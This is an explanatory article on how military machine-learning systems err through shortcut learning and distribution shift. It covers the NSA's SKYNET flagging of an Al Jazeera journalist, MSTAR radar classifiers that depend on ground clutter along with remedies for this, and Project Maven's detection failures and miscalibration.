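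### The reporter in the results

One slide gives "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN" the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. "PROB" seems to mean "probably", and Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide includes his photograph and a watch-list number, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. It does not show that he had the highest score of all 55 million.

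Zaidan told The Intercept that he was "absolutely" not a member of either group. The presentation contains no evidence that he was, and the CNN analyst Peter Bergen, who had known him for more than a decade, called him a first-class journalist. Letters from Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan also suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with him as an outsider. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to obtain Zaidan's questions for a documentary but to stay out of the details of its production, and did not want Zaidan to interview his family. A few months earlier he had worried that journalists, especially Zaidan, might be under surveillance without knowing it.

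Like couriers, reporters who interview militants travel repeatedly between cities and the areas where militants live, and contact people who are hard to reach. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and received tapes from him for broadcast. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he described journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that are not talking to each other. He also said that he published every interview, but call records show only the travel and the calls, not the broadcast that followed. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) noted that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants, so Zaidan was unlikely to be the only one with a suspicious pattern.

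On the public evidence, Zaidan was not an al-Qaeda courier, so the detector's match was false. He did receive and broadcast al-Qaeda's messages, and an agency searching for bin Laden might well want to know where he went, but that interest would not make the match correct.

The NSA analysts presented him as an example of what SKYNET could do. He was apparently already on the watch list when SKYNET flagged him, which may have reassured them. But his watch listing and his score could both have resulted from his meetings with militants, in which case the match between them would not confirm that the score was right.

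### Which errors come from a shortcut

Most of the false matches in the base-rate calculation could occur without shortcut learning. Even if the random forest had learned only real courier behaviour, from hundreds of couriers in many networks, traders, bus drivers and reporters could still resemble couriers because they travel a great deal. A false-alarm rate of 0.18% would still produce 99,000 false matches. Features that reflect real courier behaviour can be too weak to identify such a rare kind of person. More training examples help only if they make couriers easier to distinguish from other people. Otherwise, the agency needs other evidence about each person it flags.

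A shortcut would be a rule based on something the seven phones shared because their users belonged to one circle or because of how the NSA had found them, such as a particular route or a mast near one meeting place. The clearest effect would be that the forest missed more couriers from other networks. In a hypothetical case, if it missed 90% of 1,000 such couriers instead of 50%, it would find 100 instead of 500. With the same 4,400 false matches, precision would drop from 10% to about 2%. More varied training examples could correct this.

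The phones taken from intelligence reports may have made the problem worse. The analysts kept only those with interesting travel patterns, which partly explains why travel correlated with the courier label. A courier who rarely moved, or who left his phone at home, had little chance of entering the training data.

The first detector may also have relied on a shortcut. In early experiments its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it misses couriers and flags other phones at the same rate, was between 10% and 20%. It did "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, excluding those of the US and its closest intelligence partners. Part of its earlier performance probably came from separating local phones from foreign ones, which is little help in identifying couriers. The slides report no similar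 comparison with the phones of reporters or long-distance drivers.

It is unclear which kind of error the random forest made in Zaidan's case, because the analysts gave no breakdown of his score, even in the briefing for their colleagues. If he scored highly because he visited militants, the model used a feature that was relevant, since couriers visit militants too, but weak. If he scored highly because he happened to follow the same route as the seven phones, the model used a shortcut.

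### From a score to a strike

Ball called the method "bad science" if its results were used to condemn people to death, and press coverage in 2016 linked SKYNET to American drone strikes in Pakistan. No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score by itself led to a strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. The analysts called the results preliminary in the 2012 briefing. The second set of slides lists the courier models as one input among several and describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports. A courier may also be more useful to an intelligence agency alive, as when the CIA located bin Laden by tracking one with the help of phone-calling patterns.

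Metadata did play a part in killings, however. According to other Snowden documents cited by The Intercept, metadata often helped to identify drone targets. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that programmes like SKYNET chose targets alone, and more likely that they were one of several sources used by analysts and commanders. A weak score is less dangerous in that case if the other sources are independent of it. But the article warns that doubt about a person's status can then enter at several points, and that an analysis of associations may gradually replace the legal question of what the person did. It also quotes the US Defense Department's law of war manual as rejecting any legal presumption that a person in a doubtful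 case is a civilian.

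## Deep networks that read the ground around the vehicle, 2018 to 2023

A radar image can be divided into vehicle, shadow and ground. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups used this division to find out what deep neural networks trained on MSTAR were responding to. MSTAR is the image set in which Schumacher and his co-authors had found the clutter effect. Some groups hid regions of the image, and some drew heat maps of the areas that influenced the network's answer. Others calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit for a result among its contributors.

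### Hiding parts of the image

The most direct method is to black out a region of each image and count how many the network still classifies correctly. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) did this in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. They retrained AlexNet, a network designed for photographs, on complete MSTAR images until it classified 98% of the test set correctly. They then used SARbake, a public set of outlines marking the target, shadow and clutter in each image, to black out every combination of the three regions in the test set, without retraining the network on the altered images.

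Removing the clutter cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as the 27% it scored without the target. Removing the shadow cut accuracy only to 65%. The network was right 23% of the time when given the clutter alone, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten target types.

Accuracy differs widely between vehicle types, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the accuracy for each type and how many times brighter the target is than the clutter around it. The brightness ratios are converted from decibel measurements in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*.

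| Vehicle | Target brightness ÷ clutter brightness | Whole image | Target blacked out | Clutter blacked out | Clutter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTR-70 | 2.9 | 100% | 29% | 5% | 70% |
| BMP-2 | 3.0 | 96% | 29% | 11% | 9% |
| BRDM-2 | 3.1 | 99% | 88% | 9% | 37% |
| BTR-60 | 3.4 | 97% | 5% | 23% | 2% |
| 2S1 | 3.5 | 97% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| T-72 | 3.8 | 97% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| T-62 | 4.9 | 99% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
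| ZIL-131 | 5.2 | 97% | 97% | 34% | 97% |
| D7 | 6.7 | 100% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| ZSU-23-4 | 6.9 | 99% | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| All ten | | 98% | 27% | 33% | 23% |

The network clearly used a shortcut to recognise the BTR-70. It recognised 70% of the vehicle's images from the clutter alone, and almost none without it.

The network's 97% score on the ZIL-131 lorry from clutter alone may reflect a default answer rather than a learned link between the lorry and its background. The network has to assign every image to one of ten vehicles, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may answer "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain, which would give it a high score on lorries whatever the images contained. The other nine types average only about 14% from clutter alone, not far above chance.

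A similar problem affects the scores without clutter, because the network had not been trained on vehicles surrounded by black. The only two types it still recognised reliably, the D7 bulldozer and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, are the two that stand out most from their surroundings in the ordinary images. A black surround looks like extremely dark ground, so the network may have labelled most of these images as one of those two types. This is an inference from two papers that prepared the images differently. If it is right, the network was using the brightness of the ground, but the fall to 33% also partly reflects how unfamiliar the blacked-out images were.

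Some of the signal that researchers count as clutter comes from the vehicle. A radar pulse can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and its echo then appears outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues point out that such echoes carry information about the height of the vehicle's parts. The SARbake outlines, drawn from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, also do not always match the radar image. A network that depends on the clutter region may therefore be using echoes from the vehicle as well as from the grass.

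### Training on the ground alone

A second kind of masking experiment removes part of the image before training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, trained a network only on labelled clutter, with no target or shadow. It reached over 40% accuracy, according to Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. This background-only control measures how much information about the vehicle type the clutter contains, but not whether a network trained on complete images uses that information. Testing that requires masking the images given to an already trained network, as Belloni and colleagues did.

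The two kinds of experiment can give very different numbers for the same region. Belloni's network scored 34% when given only the target. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Heiligers and Huizing (2018) obtained 97.2% from the target alone and 77.0% from the shadow alone in *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*. Peng and colleagues report that Heiligers and Huizing both trained and tested on target segments, which would explain the gap, because Belloni's network was tested on isolated vehicles without having been trained on them.

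Together, the results suggest that the vehicle alone contains nearly all the information a classifier needs on MSTAR, but that a network trained in the ordinary way can fail when the ground is removed from the image.

### Heat maps

Heiligers and Huizing also drew heat maps with Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small maps, each marking where one learned pattern occurs. To explain the answer "T-72", Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for T-72 would rise if each map became slightly stronger, and uses these amounts as weights. It adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. An older method, the class activation map, produces a similar picture but needs an averaging layer after the last convolutional one, as *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) explains.

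Heiligers and Huizing concluded from the heat maps that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Heat mapping leaves the image intact, so it avoids the unfamiliar black areas that complicate masking. But the maps are coarse. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the VGG16 network on MSTAR in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*. Its final feature maps have only 4 by 4 cells for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. A vehicle of about 40 by 40 pixels in the middle of the image fills roughly two-fifths of the four central cells. The rest of those cells is ground and shadow, so a Grad-CAM map drawn from these feature maps cannot separate a turret from the grass next to it.

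Researchers have also disagreed about what a good heat map should look like. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compared six methods and found that Grad-CAM maps of radar images were too diffuse and sometimes highlighted the background. It attributed this to the way radar forms an image, and preferred two methods whose maps closely matched the vehicle's position. This is a doubtful standard for networks that may be using the background, because a map that always highlights the vehicle would hide that fault from a tester.

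*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) contradicts the main finding. It concludes from heat maps and two other explanation methods that a network trained on MSTAR used only the target and that the clutter played no role. This may have been true of that network, because networks vary a good deal in how much they use the clutter. As a general statement about networks trained on MSTAR, it is hard to reconcile with the masking results or with later tests in which researchers changed the ground. In *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, Cui, Yang and colleagues note that a class activation map, such as a Grad-CAM heat map, shows the regions behind the current answer but not how those regions would vary.

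Belloni and colleagues mapped how accuracy changed when they covered different parts of the image. They rotated and shifted the images so that every vehicle lay in the same position, then moved a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across the images of each vehicle type, five pixels at a time, and recorded the accuracy at each position. For several types, including the T-72, accuracy fell most when the square covered the highest part of the vehicle, such as the turret. For the BRDM-2 and BTR-70, accuracy fell more when the square covered the surroundings than when it covered the vehicle.

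For the ZIL-131, no position of the square mattered much. The square hides only one small area at a time, so if the network can recognise the lorry from either of two places, covering one changes nothing. A flat map can therefore mean that the network has several cues, any one of which is enough.

The group drew the same maps for a network trained without augmentation, which here meant adding copies of the training images shifted slightly sideways or up and down. This network was only about three points less accurate on MSTAR, but it seemed to rely more on the background than on the vehicle for four of the ten types. Training on shifted images helps a network concentrate on useful details, but each shift moves the vehicle and the ground around it together, so the ground remains just as good a cue. The network trained on shifted images still fell to 33% accuracy without clutter.

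### Dividing the credit

Masking results are hard to summarise because the effect of hiding one region depends on which others are visible. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to divide winnings among players who earned them together. In his method, players join one at a time, and each player's share is the average amount they add to the total across every possible order of joining.

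For an image with two regions, target and clutter, let *v* be the network's accuracy with only the named regions visible. The credits are

credit(target) = ½ [*v*(target) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(clutter)]

credit(clutter) = ½ [*v*(clutter) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(target)].

A hypothetical network has an accuracy of 10% when shown neither target nor clutter, 90% when shown only the target, 60% when shown only the clutter and 98% when shown both. If the target is added first, it raises accuracy by 80 points and the clutter then adds 8. If the clutter is added first, it adds 50 points and the target then adds 38. The target's credit is the average of 80 and 38, or 59 points, and the clutter's is the average of 50 and 8, or 29 points. The two credits sum to the 88-point gain from 10% to 98%.

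The Shapley value takes into account both the loss from removing the clutter and the gain from showing it alone. For this network, blacking out only the clutter produces a loss of 8 points, which a tester who ran no other test might dismiss. Showing only the clutter produces a gain of 50 points over showing nothing, a result that might alarm a tester who saw it alone.

Belloni's accuracies allow the same calculation for three regions, which can appear in six orders. Assuming 10% accuracy on a completely black image, the target contributes 41.5 percentage points (about 47% of the combined total), the clutter 33 (about 38%) and the shadow 13.5 (about 15%).

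*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* applied Shapley values to eight networks, using each network's raw score for the correct vehicle type instead of accuracy. It filled hidden regions with faint random noise because a radar shadow is already nearly black, so blacking it out would change little. For A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the target received 45% of the credit, the clutter 36% and the shadow 20%. These shares are closer to those from Belloni's accuracies than one would expect, given the different networks and measures, and the resemblance may be partly luck.

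Across the eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. ConvNeXtTiny had both the highest share and the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, so no one could have told from the test scores which network used the ground most. In A-ConvNet, the clutter's share rose early in training, which is consistent with networks' tendency to learn easy cues first. For the four vehicle types with the lowest contrast against their ground, the target's credit in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning that showing the vehicle lowered the correct answer's score on average.

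The paper also measured the interaction between regions. For two regions, the measure is *v*(both) − *v*(target) − *v*(clutter) + *v*(nothing). In the invented example it is −42, because either region can largely substitute for the other. In all eight real networks the figure for target and clutter was positive, so the two together contributed more than the sum of their separate effects. Belloni's T-72 shows the same pattern. The network recognised 16% of the T-72 images from the target alone, none from the clutter alone, and 94% from both together. It seems to have learned the combination of this particular tank and this particular ground more than either one separately.

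### Brightness and texture

The same paper looked for what in the clutter reveals the vehicle type. One candidate is the signal-to-clutter ratio, the brightness ratio in the table of vehicles above. For every vehicle type, the ratio in the test images is within about 8% of the ratio in the training images. The ratio depends partly on how strongly the vehicle reflects, but it also changes if the vehicle moves to brighter or darker ground.

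To test whether the networks used this ratio, the researchers brightened or darkened the clutter in each image so that the target was 3.5 to 5 times as bright, with the ratio chosen at random regardless of vehicle type. This left the texture of the clutter intact.

| Network | Size (million weights) | Clutter's share of the credit | Share after changing the brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 7% |
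| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 11% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31% | 24% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33% | 24% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34% | 23% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39% | 37% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 38% | 36% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.8 | 50% | 45% |

When the brightness cue was removed, the clutter lost most of its influence in the two smallest networks and very little in the three largest. The paper argues that large networks have enough capacity to memorise the texture of the ground, so they rely little on brightness. But the three largest networks also started from weights trained on photographs, so size may not be the whole reason. The paper acknowledges that structure and training method also affect the result.

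Evening out the brightness of the ground is therefore not enough to remove the shortcut. It also reduced test accuracy in every network by 3 to 15 points.

### Moving the vehicles to new ground

The most practical question is how a classifier will perform when the vehicle is in another field, and Peng and colleagues came closest to testing this. They kept the target and shadow in each test image but replaced the clutter with random patches from large MSTAR scenes recorded by the same radar. They tested six networks this way, first after ordinary training and then after applying their own remedy, contrastive feature alignment.

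| Network | Ordinary training, original ground | Ordinary training, new ground | With alignment, new ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 50.3% | 97.1% |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 48.8% | 97.1% |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 41.7% | 96.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 23.4% | 90.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 33.2% | 94.1% |

After ordinary training, every network lost at least 47 points on the new ground. The networks lost between 24 and 63 points even when the original ground was only made darker, by a factor of about 1.4.

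These losses are larger than the Shapley values that Peng and colleagues also calculated might suggest. Clutter accounted for only 24% of A-ConvNet's confidence, yet the network lost almost half its accuracy. A Shapley value describes how a network reaches its answers on the original images, where the ground and the vehicle indicate the same class. New ground can indicate the wrong class, which is worse than providing no information.

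Part of the loss may come from the editing, because pasting a vehicle onto other ground leaves an artificial edge and removes the echoes that bounced between the vehicle and the ground. But the edited images still contained enough information for the retrained networks to recognise at least nine vehicles in ten (last column of the table).

### Remedies that remove or replace the ground

As a remedy, Heiligers and Huizing suggested training the network on the vehicle segment of each image alone, without the ground. On MSTAR this gave 97.2% accuracy, close to the 97.6% from complete images.

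Peng and colleagues object that the user needs an equally precise outline for every new image. The SARbake outlines come from a model of the correct vehicle, which a user cannot choose before knowing what the vehicle is. Such an outline may also help the classifier, because a segment cut to the shape of a T-72 reveals that shape even where the radar image is unclear. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* avoids revealing the shape in its own target-only tests by cutting a square of the same size around every vehicle, which leaves some ground in the square.

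Removing everything except the target also removes the shadow, which contains useful information about the vehicle's shape. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* keeps the shadow by giving the network its outline along with the target region. However, shadows change with the angle of the radar, so the added cue is unstable.

Another remedy keeps the ground in the image but varies it. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, placed training vehicles on various kinds of clutter to better prepare the network for a change of background. If a T-62 appears on many fields during training, and other vehicles appear on the same fields, the ground no longer predicts the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites Geng and colleagues for a fall in accuracy to between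 50% and 60% when the test clutter is swapped. This figure measures the loss from swapping the clutter, not the gain from training on varied clutter, and roughly agrees with the better results after ordinary training in Peng's test.

Peng's experiments give a better idea of that gain because the alignment method they test also begins by replacing clutter. The method copies each training image, keeping the target and shadow but replacing the surroundings with random noise four times out of five and blanking them otherwise. The network learns to classify both versions and is penalised for responding differently to them.

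The penalty works on the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to a different pattern. A channel that gives the same output for both versions is presumably responding to the vehicle or its shadow, and one whose output changes is responding to the clutter. The method squares the difference in each channel and weights the result in proportion to its size, so a channel with twice the average squared difference contributes four times as much to the penalty as an average channel. Training then reduces the network's dependence on the channels that changed most. The outlines are needed only during training, which avoids the main objection to segmentation.

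All six networks performed nearly as well on new ground as on the original, as the table shows, and their accuracy on the original images fell by at most 1.3 points. The clutter's share of the confidence dropped below 10% in each network. When Peng and colleagues left out the penalty and trained only on the replaced clutter, accuracy on new ground was more than four points lower. Ordinary training had led to losses of 47 points or more, which suggests that most of the improvement came from varying the ground and a smaller part from the penalty. Using only one of the two kinds of replacement, noise or blank, reduced accuracy by about 2 points in one case and 37 in the other.

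After alignment, the three networks designed for photographs still lost between 17 and 22 points when the researchers made the original clutter 1.4 times brighter, while the three designed for radar lost less than 5.

### A remedy without new ground

Dong and colleagues tried to suppress the background without outlines or replacement clutter. They started by masking everything outside a central square and enlarging the square in steps from 40 by 40 pixels to the full 128 by 128. Accuracy fell as the square included more background. This seems to contradict the other studies, since one would expect accuracy to rise if the ground helps a network identify the vehicle.

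Both findings can be true. The ground contains a usable cue but also a lot of random variation, and a network trained on a small data set may learn some of both. In Dong's experiments, VGG16 without augmentation reached only 92.8% on complete images, compared with about 98% for the best networks in the other studies, so it may have learned more of the random variation.

The proposed remedy, a causal regulariser, treats the background as a confounder, something that influences the answer without being a proper cause of it. In theory, averaging the prediction over the different components of the image's features prevents the background from affecting the result. In practice, a second network assigns a weight to each feature from the first, ideally high for features of the vehicle and low for features of the ground. Training minimises the first network's usual classification error plus a second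 one, calculated from the weighted features and multiplied by a constant. A constant of 0.1 worked best.

The method raised accuracy on the standard MSTAR test for all four networks that Dong and colleagues tried, from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16 and from 98.4% to 99.2% for A-ConvNet. They also ran two harder tests with VGG16. On images taken at a depression angle of 30° instead of 17°, accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.4%. On five T-72 tanks that were not in the training data, it rose from 90.9% to 94.0%, with gains for each tank ranging from half a point to seven and a half points.

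These are real improvements in accuracy, but none of the tests moved the vehicles to different ground, so the tests cannot show that the networks stopped using the ground. The networks may still use it, because the second network learns its weights from the same images and labels as the first, and nothing in the training identifies which features belong to the ground. In MSTAR the ground predicts the vehicle, so weighting ground features heavily can reduce the error too. The second network also adds capacity, which might raise accuracy by itself.

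### One data set

Almost all of this work is limited because its images come from MSTAR. Even Peng's test took its new backgrounds from MSTAR scenes recorded by the same radar, so it changed the surroundings but not the sensor or the vehicles.

Belloni and colleagues also used a second data set, which their group had made at Cranfield University by imaging three model military vehicles, each about a metre and a half long, in a laboratory. The backgrounds differed between training and testing. Augmentation, which here included added noise as well as shifted images, raised accuracy from 79% to 92% on this set and from 96% to 98% on MSTAR. The laboratory set differed in other ways, such as the position of the turrets, but the comparison suggests that a network can score highly on MSTAR and still have a weakness that shows under less familiar conditions. The group had no outlines for the laboratory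 images, so it could not repeat the test that had shown the role of the clutter. Researchers later ran background-only and target-only controls on ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set of vehicle images from several kinds of terrain.

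## American detectors in tests and in the field, 2017 to 2024

Anyone can take an MSTAR image apart to see what a classifier responds to, but the US military keeps its detectors, and most of the video they search, out of public view. Project Maven, its best-known computer vision programme, has been exempt for years from journalists' freedom of information requests. Outsiders know about its errors mainly from officials' remarks and from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed many of the people who built and used the system. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's even-handedness but notes that readers might wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view.

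### What Maven looked for

Maven began in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than people could watch. Analysts sometimes examined as little as 4% of it, Manson told The Verge in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, wanted software to watch it. For an early demonstration, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The Pentagon publicly described Maven as a tool for sorting footage, but Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use it for targeting, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book.

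Detection is harder than the task given to the radar classifiers tested on MSTAR, which only have to classify one centred object. A detector has to find every object in a whole frame of video and classify each one. It typically draws a box around each candidate and attaches a category and a confidence score, and the operator sees only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. A detector can miss an object, draw a box around nothing, or assign a real object to the wrong category.

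A single accuracy figure for a detector is ambiguous because it may mean precision, the share of boxes that are correct, or recall, the share of real objects that get a correct box. Suppose footage shows 100 vehicles, and a detector draws 200 boxes, 80 of them around vehicles. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. If the operator raises the threshold and the detector draws 60 boxes, 54 of them correct, precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 54%. Most people who quote figures for Maven do not specify which they mean.

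### First use in Somalia, Iraq and Syria

The first Maven models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. In December 2017 the military introduced the models in Iraq and Syria, and at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed.

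Cukor wanted minimally tested software in real wars because he thought only use would make it reliable and teach soldiers to trust it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Maven's staff repeatedly labelled data, trained models, gave them to users and collected their comments. This cycle gets new examples to the developers quickly, but operators can only report the errors they notice, and they are more likely to notice a box around a cloud than a man the software failed to mark.

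The special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with help from a contractor, they found that its detections of people and vehicles were sometimes useful. During one raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the algorithms' early errors included labelling clouds as school buses in Somalia and, the next year, trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan. An unfamiliar country does not easily explain the cloud errors, because the models had trained on Somali footage. That footage would have contained few school buses, so the category may have come from another image collection. No public test shows which features of the clouds triggered the label.

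### Jungle and snow

The drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines is a better candidate for a learned shortcut. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines. The background was dusty, yellowish ground in Afghanistan and dense green jungle in the Philippines. This is the closest case in the public record to the old tank story, and it may have the same kind of cause. If nearly everyone in the training footage stood on pale ground, a detector could do well by marking small dark shapes on a pale surface, but it would fail in the jungle. Such a rule might also explain why Maven mistook Afghan trees for people.

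But jungle also hides people, so a detector that had learned only what a human body looks like would still miss someone standing behind leaves, as would many analysts. To separate the two explanations, testers could paste fully visible figures from the Philippine footage onto pale ground and green ground of equal contrast. If the detector finds the figures only on pale ground, it depends on the ground. Testers could also run it on Afghan footage with no people in it and see what it marks.

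Manson also reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures.

Snow caused similar trouble in Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms had been trained for desert conditions in the Middle East and Afghanistan and could not recognise tanks in snow. American staff collected new satellite images of Russian equipment and sent them home for rapid retraining, which made the models much better at finding tanks. Manson said in the podcast conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the new images included the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv.

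The quick recovery suggests that the models had lacked suitable examples, but it does not show what they relied on after retraining. Tanks in a convoy follow one another along a road, so a model that learned largely from the convoy could have come to depend on the road or the spacing between tanks. It would then miss a single tank in a wood. Testing the retrained models on scattered tanks would have shown whether they had this problem.

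Maven also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A shortcut is a less likely explanation here, because the turret is part of the tank. The developers also had to decide how to label such tanks, since a burnt-out hull may still count as a tank in a set of training images but is rarely worth attacking.

In an often-quoted comparison, Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that had used Maven to support Ukraine, correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. A human score on the same snowy images would show how much of that fall came from tanks being harder to see. *Model major-general*, a briefing in The Economist, also reported that Maven had not met its stated aim of matching or exceeding human performance, and mentioned partly hidden weapons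 as a difficulty.

The figures in Manson's 2026 book were published more recently but do not update that comparison, because the drop from 70% to 30% concerns other countries and is given without a human score. The book also reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after the military had begun using it in Ukraine.

Because most of a battlefield is empty, false detections at that rate can far outnumber correct ones. If Maven searched 100 square kilometres containing 50 military vehicles and found every one, it would also produce 1,000 false detections. Fewer than one detection in 20 would be correct, and people would have to remove the rest. On its busiest day in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 "points of interest" to Ukraine with Maven's help. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: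 "Accept. Accept. Accept." The value of such a review depends on how many false detections the officer catches, and no figure for that has been made public.

### Wrong three times in four, at 90% confidence

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental targeting program. There is no public sign that the program belonged to Maven. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident. He blamed the people who had given it "the wrong training data".

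This is distribution shift, because at least three conditions changed together after training: the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles. A missile that looks like a long body on a launcher from the side may look like a thin bar from above.

The program was also badly calibrated. When a well-calibrated program gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. This program was 90% confident but only 25% accurate, a gap of 65 percentage points. The error is larger when expressed as odds, which an analyst needs to combine the answer with other evidence. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right, but the true odds were 1 to 3, so an analyst who relied on the program's confidence would have overstated the odds by a factor of 27.

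A common way of calculating confidence explains how this can happen. A network produces a raw score for each possible answer, and for two possible answers the confidence in the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where *d* is the first raw score minus the second. A difference of about 2.2 gives 90%. Nothing in the formula measures how far the new image is from anything in the training data. An unfamiliar image still produces two scores, and if they happen to lie far apart, the confidence is high.

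Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant. Halving them would lower the confidence from 90% to 75%. Developers choose the constant using images whose answers they know, so a constant chosen on oblique images would be right only for oblique images. Dividing both scores by the same number also does not change which one is higher, so the program would still give the same answers. A stricter confidence threshold would not have helped much in Simpson's test either if most of the wrong answers came with confidence near 90%.

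His account does not establish that the program had learned a shortcut. A program that had learned the side view of a missile perfectly and ignored the surroundings could fail just as badly from above. To find out whether this one used the surroundings, testers would have to return to the original sensor and angle and change only the image content.

| Test on oblique images | Program that relies on the missile | Program that relies on the surroundings |
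|---|---|---|
| Missile kept, ground replaced | Still finds the missile | Misses it in many images |
| Missile erased, ground kept | Reports nothing | Still reports a missile |

After that they could change the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles one at a time, as researchers have since done with the viewing angle in radar images. If every training image contained exactly one missile, the program may have learned to report only one. It would then find at most one missile in a new image containing four, even if the viewing angle caused no errors.

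Adding images from above, as Simpson's diagnosis suggests, would help with that angle but might leave the program just as overconfident at the next unfamiliar one. Suitable images can also be scarce. The military may have plenty of overhead imagery of an object but hardly any from other positions, and it cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles at will. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. If only the missiles in such a set are artificial, a detector may learn to recognise traces of the editing, which would be another shortcut. Simpson did not think the result was a reason for the Air Force to stop pursuing automated detection.

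### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat, 35, home from their day's work at an olive press. A helicopter attack killed both Qurmos. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

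Manson's book was the first public account of Maven's role in the raid. Shabibi writes that most American surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Airwars published Shabibi's investigation jointly with The Intercept, which titled it *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The investigation combines Manson's reporting on the detection with what Barakat told NPR, and treats the vehicle in both accounts as the same one.

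If that is right, Maven's detector correctly marked a vehicle at Barisha. The detection could not show whether the men inside were fighters, so someone had to judge that from the vehicle's position, its movement and the raid nearby. A background-only test would not have exposed a fault, and a more accurate detector would have marked the same vehicle. The strike is therefore evidence of how people used a correct detection, not of shortcut learning.

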